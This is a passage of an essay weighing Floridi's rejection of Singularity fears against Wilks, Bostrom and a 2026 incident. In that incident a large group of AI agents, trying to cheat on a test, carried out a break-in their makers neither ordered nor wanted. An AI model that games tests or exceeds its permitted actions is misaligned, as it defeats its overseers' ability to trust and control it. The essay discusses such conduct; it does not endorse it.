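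Floridi could count careless deployment as misuse. He would then be right about Hugging Face, but only because almost any harm from a machine would count as misuse, since people make and run all machines. He would also be agreeing with many Singularitarians, who expect disaster to come from people who build powerful machines and fail to control them.

The incident gives the Singularitarians limited support. It shows that a large group of agents can do serious things that their makers neither ordered nor wanted. But the agents were trying to cheat on a test, not take over the world, and the break-in was not an intelligence explosion.

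### A more modest rejection

In recent interviews, Floridi allows for such events more than he did in his 2022 article. In Scienza in rete's *L'intelligenza artificiale come progetto umano*, he describes AI as an "active tool" that can do a great deal on its own. In Avvenire's *Il filosofo Floridi* (2026), he says that a hammer doesn't change its user and remains a hammer even when used as a weapon, whereas AI reshapes the environment in which people act. He fears that people who delegate more and more decisions to AI will lose their judgement and sense of responsibility, which can happen even if nobody misuses it.

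Floridi hasn't changed his mind about the Singularity. Adnkronos' *Floridi sull'AI* reports that in October 2026 he called debates about machine consciousness useless and said the open question is who controls the chips, electricity, water and cables on which AI depends. The headline of Instituto Humanitas Unisinos' *A teoria do apocalipse da IA é a soma de desinformação* (2026), an interview from December, quotes him attributing the theory of an AI apocalypse to disinformation, propaganda, interests and greed.

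Wilks rejected the usual Singularity story on narrower grounds. He asked why a superintelligence that could override its programming would keep one fixed goal, and why there would be only one such machine when several might cooperate. He concluded that superintelligence is highly unlikely to develop as Bostrom imagines, but that nobody should be "sanguine" about the harm AI could do. Bostrom has an answer to the question about goals, which is that a machine with a goal has a reason to keep it. But Wilks's conclusion doesn't depend on whether computers can understand, and it would still hold if machines became much more capable.

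Floridi could adopt a similar position without giving up much. He would have to say that nobody has shown superintelligence to be likely, rather than that it won't happen, and accept that machines may do serious unintended harm. He could keep his criticism of bad arguments on both sides, his account of agency and his concern about powerful companies, but he could no longer tell people not to worry about the subject.

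The change would also affect what he recommends. In September 2026, two months after the break-in, he told Fontevecchia (2026), in *Luciano Floridi*, that people should adopt AI intelligently and critically rather than try to slow it down. That is sensible advice if supervisors can keep up with the agents they deploy. If they can't, slowing down is one of the few ways to give them time. We can't work out which situation we are in from the claim that the agents understand nothing.
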